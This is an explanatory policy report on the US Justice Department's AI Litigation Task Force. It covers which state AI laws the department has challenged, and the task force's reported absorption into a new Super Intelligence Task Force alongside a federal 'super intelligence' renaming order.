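The department's restraint toward the frontier-model laws is harder to explain, because both consist largely of disclosure duties, which the order singles out for review. One likely reason is that the department lacks a willing partner for a lawsuit. The companies these laws cover have been fairly friendly to them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed a similar bill in Illinois. If the department sued alone, it would face the standing problems it avoided in Colorado and Minnesota.

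That explanation fails for AB 2013, because xAI sued California over it in 2025. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* scheduled a hearing for February 23, 2026, more than six weeks after Bondi created the task force. The department could easily have written a statement of interest, which doesn't require standing. But the administration first went to court against a state AI law in April, when it intervened in the Colorado case, so the department had filed nothing in the California case by the hearing date.

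The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech center at Columbia University, argued in a brief filed there in July, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that courts should be relatively tolerant of laws that make companies disclose accurate facts about their products, and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Other parties were still filing briefs then, and a federal brief remains possible. The department is clearly interested in the subject, given what it told the New York court about training data in September.

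### Is there a pattern?

Party is a weak explanation for the department's choices. Colorado and Minnesota both had Democratic governors, but so do California and New York, and the department has not acted against their frontier-model laws. The nudification ban was also hardly partisan, since only one legislator voted against it.

**A company had already sued** before both of the department's challenges, and each time it was xAI. An existing lawsuit seems close to a requirement, but the California case shows that it is not enough. The department also did not support xAI every time it had the chance, which counts against the simplest theory of favoritism.

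A law's subject is less helpful in explaining whether the department opposed it. Colorado's law was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and Minnesota's is about sexual images. The two have little in common except that both hold companies responsible for what their systems produce, while SB 53 and AB 2013 mainly require companies to publish information.

Both laws could punish a company for something it did not intend, and the department complained about this in both cases. Colorado's original statute covered disparities that nobody had planned, and Minnesota's ban applies even when a user defeats the company's safeguards. Texas's own law on nudification is much closer to the federal approach that the department praised in its Minnesota filing. It makes the owner of a website or app liable if the owner knew that the person in the image had not consented, or failed to remove the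 image promptly when told, according to Levy and Ortutay. But Texas is a Republican state, so its law would have been an unlikely target in any case.

Two challenges are too few to distinguish between these explanations. If half of all the candidate laws came from Democratic states and the department chose two at random, both would come from Democratic states a quarter of the time. The department's choice was also limited to targets xAI had picked. Colorado, California and Minnesota, the states xAI is known to have sued over AI laws, all had Democratic governors, so any partisan tilt could come from xAI's choices.

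New York's RAISE Act will provide some further evidence. The department joined the Colorado case 67 days before Colorado's law was due to start. The RAISE Act reached the same point before its own start date on October 26, 2026, and the department does not appear to have filed anything.

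## Has the Super Intelligence Task Force replaced it?

The Super Intelligence Task Force has probably replaced it, at least on paper. Attorney General Todd Blanche reportedly wrote in an internal memo dated October 13, 2026, that the new task force would absorb the AI Litigation Task Force. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to a November report by the news site Nextgov. The memo does not appear to be public, and the department does not seem to have announced the merger or said whether it has happened.

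The Super Intelligence Task Force is part of the Justice Department and goes after people, companies and foreign governments that misuse AI. It is easy to confuse with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that works on AI policy.

### The White House's Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4, 2026. He gave it the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton chairs it, and his co-chair is Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management.

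The group has 120 days to work out its recommendations to the president. The period began on October 15, when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It therefore ends on February 12, 2027.

At the same meeting the group commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. The report will cover three areas:

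- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses;
- the control and accountability of AI models.

State laws are not on that list, but the group's recommendations could still affect them. If Trump adopted Kupor's idea of dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, and those agencies issued binding rules, the Justice Department could argue that the rules preempt state laws, an argument it has mostly lacked so far.

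### Why the department now writes "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A week later, Trent McCotter, the acting deputy attorney general, told Justice Department employees to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in public statements, policy documents and other official records, and in court filings "when appropriate" (Goudsward, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’ under Trump order*, 2026).

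AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains. In the department's documents, the word now means AI in general, including software that sorts résumés.

The change makes the task force harder to trace. Even if Blanche had kept it unchanged, a new document might call it the "SI Litigation Task Force" and describe its targets as "state SI laws". A search for the old name would miss that document, so the name's absence from recent records is only weak evidence that the task force no longer exists. In early December, however, Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

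State legislatures do not have to use Trump's terms, and a department lawyer challenging California's SB 53 would still have to quote a statute about "artificial intelligence". This may be one reason McCotter left some discretion over court filings.

Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A definition might help settle what counts as a "State AI law". The 60 days ended on November 28, but eight days later Giella wrote that the term's definition was still causing confusion.

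### How the department's two task forces compare

| | AI Litigation Task Force | Super Intelligence Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Created January 9, 2026 | Announced November 5, 2026 |
| Founding document | Bondi's one-page memo, which is public | Apparently Blanche's memo of October 13, which is not |
| Leaders | The attorney general or a designee as chair, the associate attorney general as vice chair | Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss |
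| Purpose | To challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy | To coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI |
| Whom it acts against | States | Foreign governments, criminal organizations, and people or companies that break the law |
| White House contact | Four advisers, whom it must consult "from time to time" | Jay Clayton, as chair of the Super Intelligence Force |

Woodward is vice chair of the AI Litigation Task Force by virtue of his office, and he leads the Super Intelligence Task Force with Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general. Weiss's title puts him in the deputy attorney general's office, which Bondi had also asked for a representative. The new task force's leaders therefore come from two of the four offices in her memo. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which closely follows the department's release,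 does not name the other two, the Civil Division and the solicitor general's office.

A merger would remove the attorney general from the formal leadership. Blanche could still make the final decision on any lawsuit against a state, since Woodward and Weiss both rank below him.

The new body's stated purpose could include the old task force's job of challenging state laws. "Civil enforcement" usually means suing a person or company for breaking federal law, but a lawsuit against a state is also a civil case. Stanciuc adds that the new body will set priorities and write rules for prosecuting AI crimes. The department did not give the new body's staff numbers or cost.

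### Advice to companies, not lawsuits against states

The new task force's main public product by early December was guidance on corporate compliance programs, the systems companies use to prevent and detect lawbreaking by their own people. The Department of Justice (2026) released it on December 3 for prosecutors assessing companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors generally consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek.

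The guidance fits the White House's approach to AI safety, which relies heavily on companies policing themselves. Curi reported that Kupor and other officials see outside audits and direct reporting to corporate boards as a serious check because they carry consequences under securities law. Goudsward noted that Trump has resisted new regulation but promised that the Justice Department would rein in the technology if necessary. The Super Intelligence Task Force gives the department a way to do that without new rules.

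It could also make the older task force's work more awkward. When the department released the guidance, Weiss urged companies to limit what their AI agents may do, monitor the effects in real time and "welcome independent testing". In November he had called for regular reporting on AI risks and strong internal controls. States have sought similar measures, such as the incident reports in SB 53 and the outside audits in the Illinois bill.

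Suppose the department challenged the imaginary law requiring yearly tests of AI bookkeeping software as an undue burden on interstate commerce. The state's lawyers would quote Weiss to show that the tests have benefits. The department could reply that it encourages testing while the state compels it. That is a real difference, but the quote would make it harder for the department to call the tests pointless.

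### Does any document end the older task force?

No public document appears to end, merge or rename the AI Litigation Task Force. The best evidence that it is losing its separate existence is the reported memo. The report is credible because it gives the memo's author and exact date. Blanche also had the authority to make the change, since Bondi created the task force by memo and a later attorney general can replace that memo. Putting both bodies under Woodward would also make administrative sense.

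In an article published on November 8, Stanciuc wrote that the new body "will" absorb the older one, which does not establish that it had done so by then. The wording is also secondhand, so it is unclear whether Blanche said "absorb" or what he meant by it.

The department's public statements offer no evidence of the merger. J News Network's account of the November announcement mentions neither state laws nor the older task force. The closest it comes to the old mandate is Woodward's promise to "promote innovation". The Department of Justice's December release doesn't mention the older task force either. But a press release about prosecuting fraud is an unlikely place to explain an internal reorganization, so these omissions are only weak evidence against the memo.

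Blanche still seems to want to limit regulation. In late September, about two weeks before the date on the memo, he said of new AI laws, "We don't need it", and pointed to existing regulations and cautious enforcement, according to Charles (2026), in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*. He is unlikely to have become friendly to state AI laws in the meantime, so if he did merge the task force, he probably did not mean to abandon its work. But we can't tell from his remark which officials he wanted to do that work.

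The department's court filings also do not show whether the new body has replaced the task force. The last known filing on a state AI law, the Minnesota statement of August 18, predates the naming order, the memo and the new body. A new filing might show who is in charge, but the department did not credit the task force even when it challenged Colorado's law.

### What would a merger change?

If the AI Litigation Task Force survives as a unit inside the Super Intelligence Task Force, its members could keep doing the same job and report to Woodward and Weiss. If Blanche dissolved it and gave its job to the new task force, the department would no longer have a group devoted only to state AI laws.

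Dissolving the AI Litigation Task Force would be hard to reconcile with Trump's order, which calls for a body whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws. The Super Intelligence Task Force also prosecutes fraud, and Blanche cannot amend an executive order with a memo. He could argue that Bondi set up the original task force in January as instructed and that Trump did not say how long it had to last. In practice, only Trump could hold him to the order. Keeping the older task force as a unit of the new one would avoid the conflict, so that is more likely.

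The task force's status could matter because the grant conditions in section 5 of the order depend on a challenge by the task force. If it no longer existed, a state could argue that a later lawsuit by the department did not count. The department would answer that the new body had taken over the job. That argument would probably succeed, but the department might have to produce Blanche's memo to support it.

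A merger would not reduce the Department of Justice's power to sue states, which it still uses in other fields. On the day it released the compliance guidance, the department announced a second lawsuit against Illinois over in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, after the state amended its law but kept the benefit.

The larger effect would probably be that state laws receive less attention. The new body has to deal with foreign hackers, criminal gangs and corporate fraud, so a state disclosure rule may seem less urgent, especially when no company has sued over it.

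Companies might also become more careful about asking for help, because the merged body would both hear their complaints about state laws and coordinate cases against companies that misuse AI. If the maker of the bookkeeping software complained about the yearly test, the officials reading its letter might ask what the company's own tests had found.
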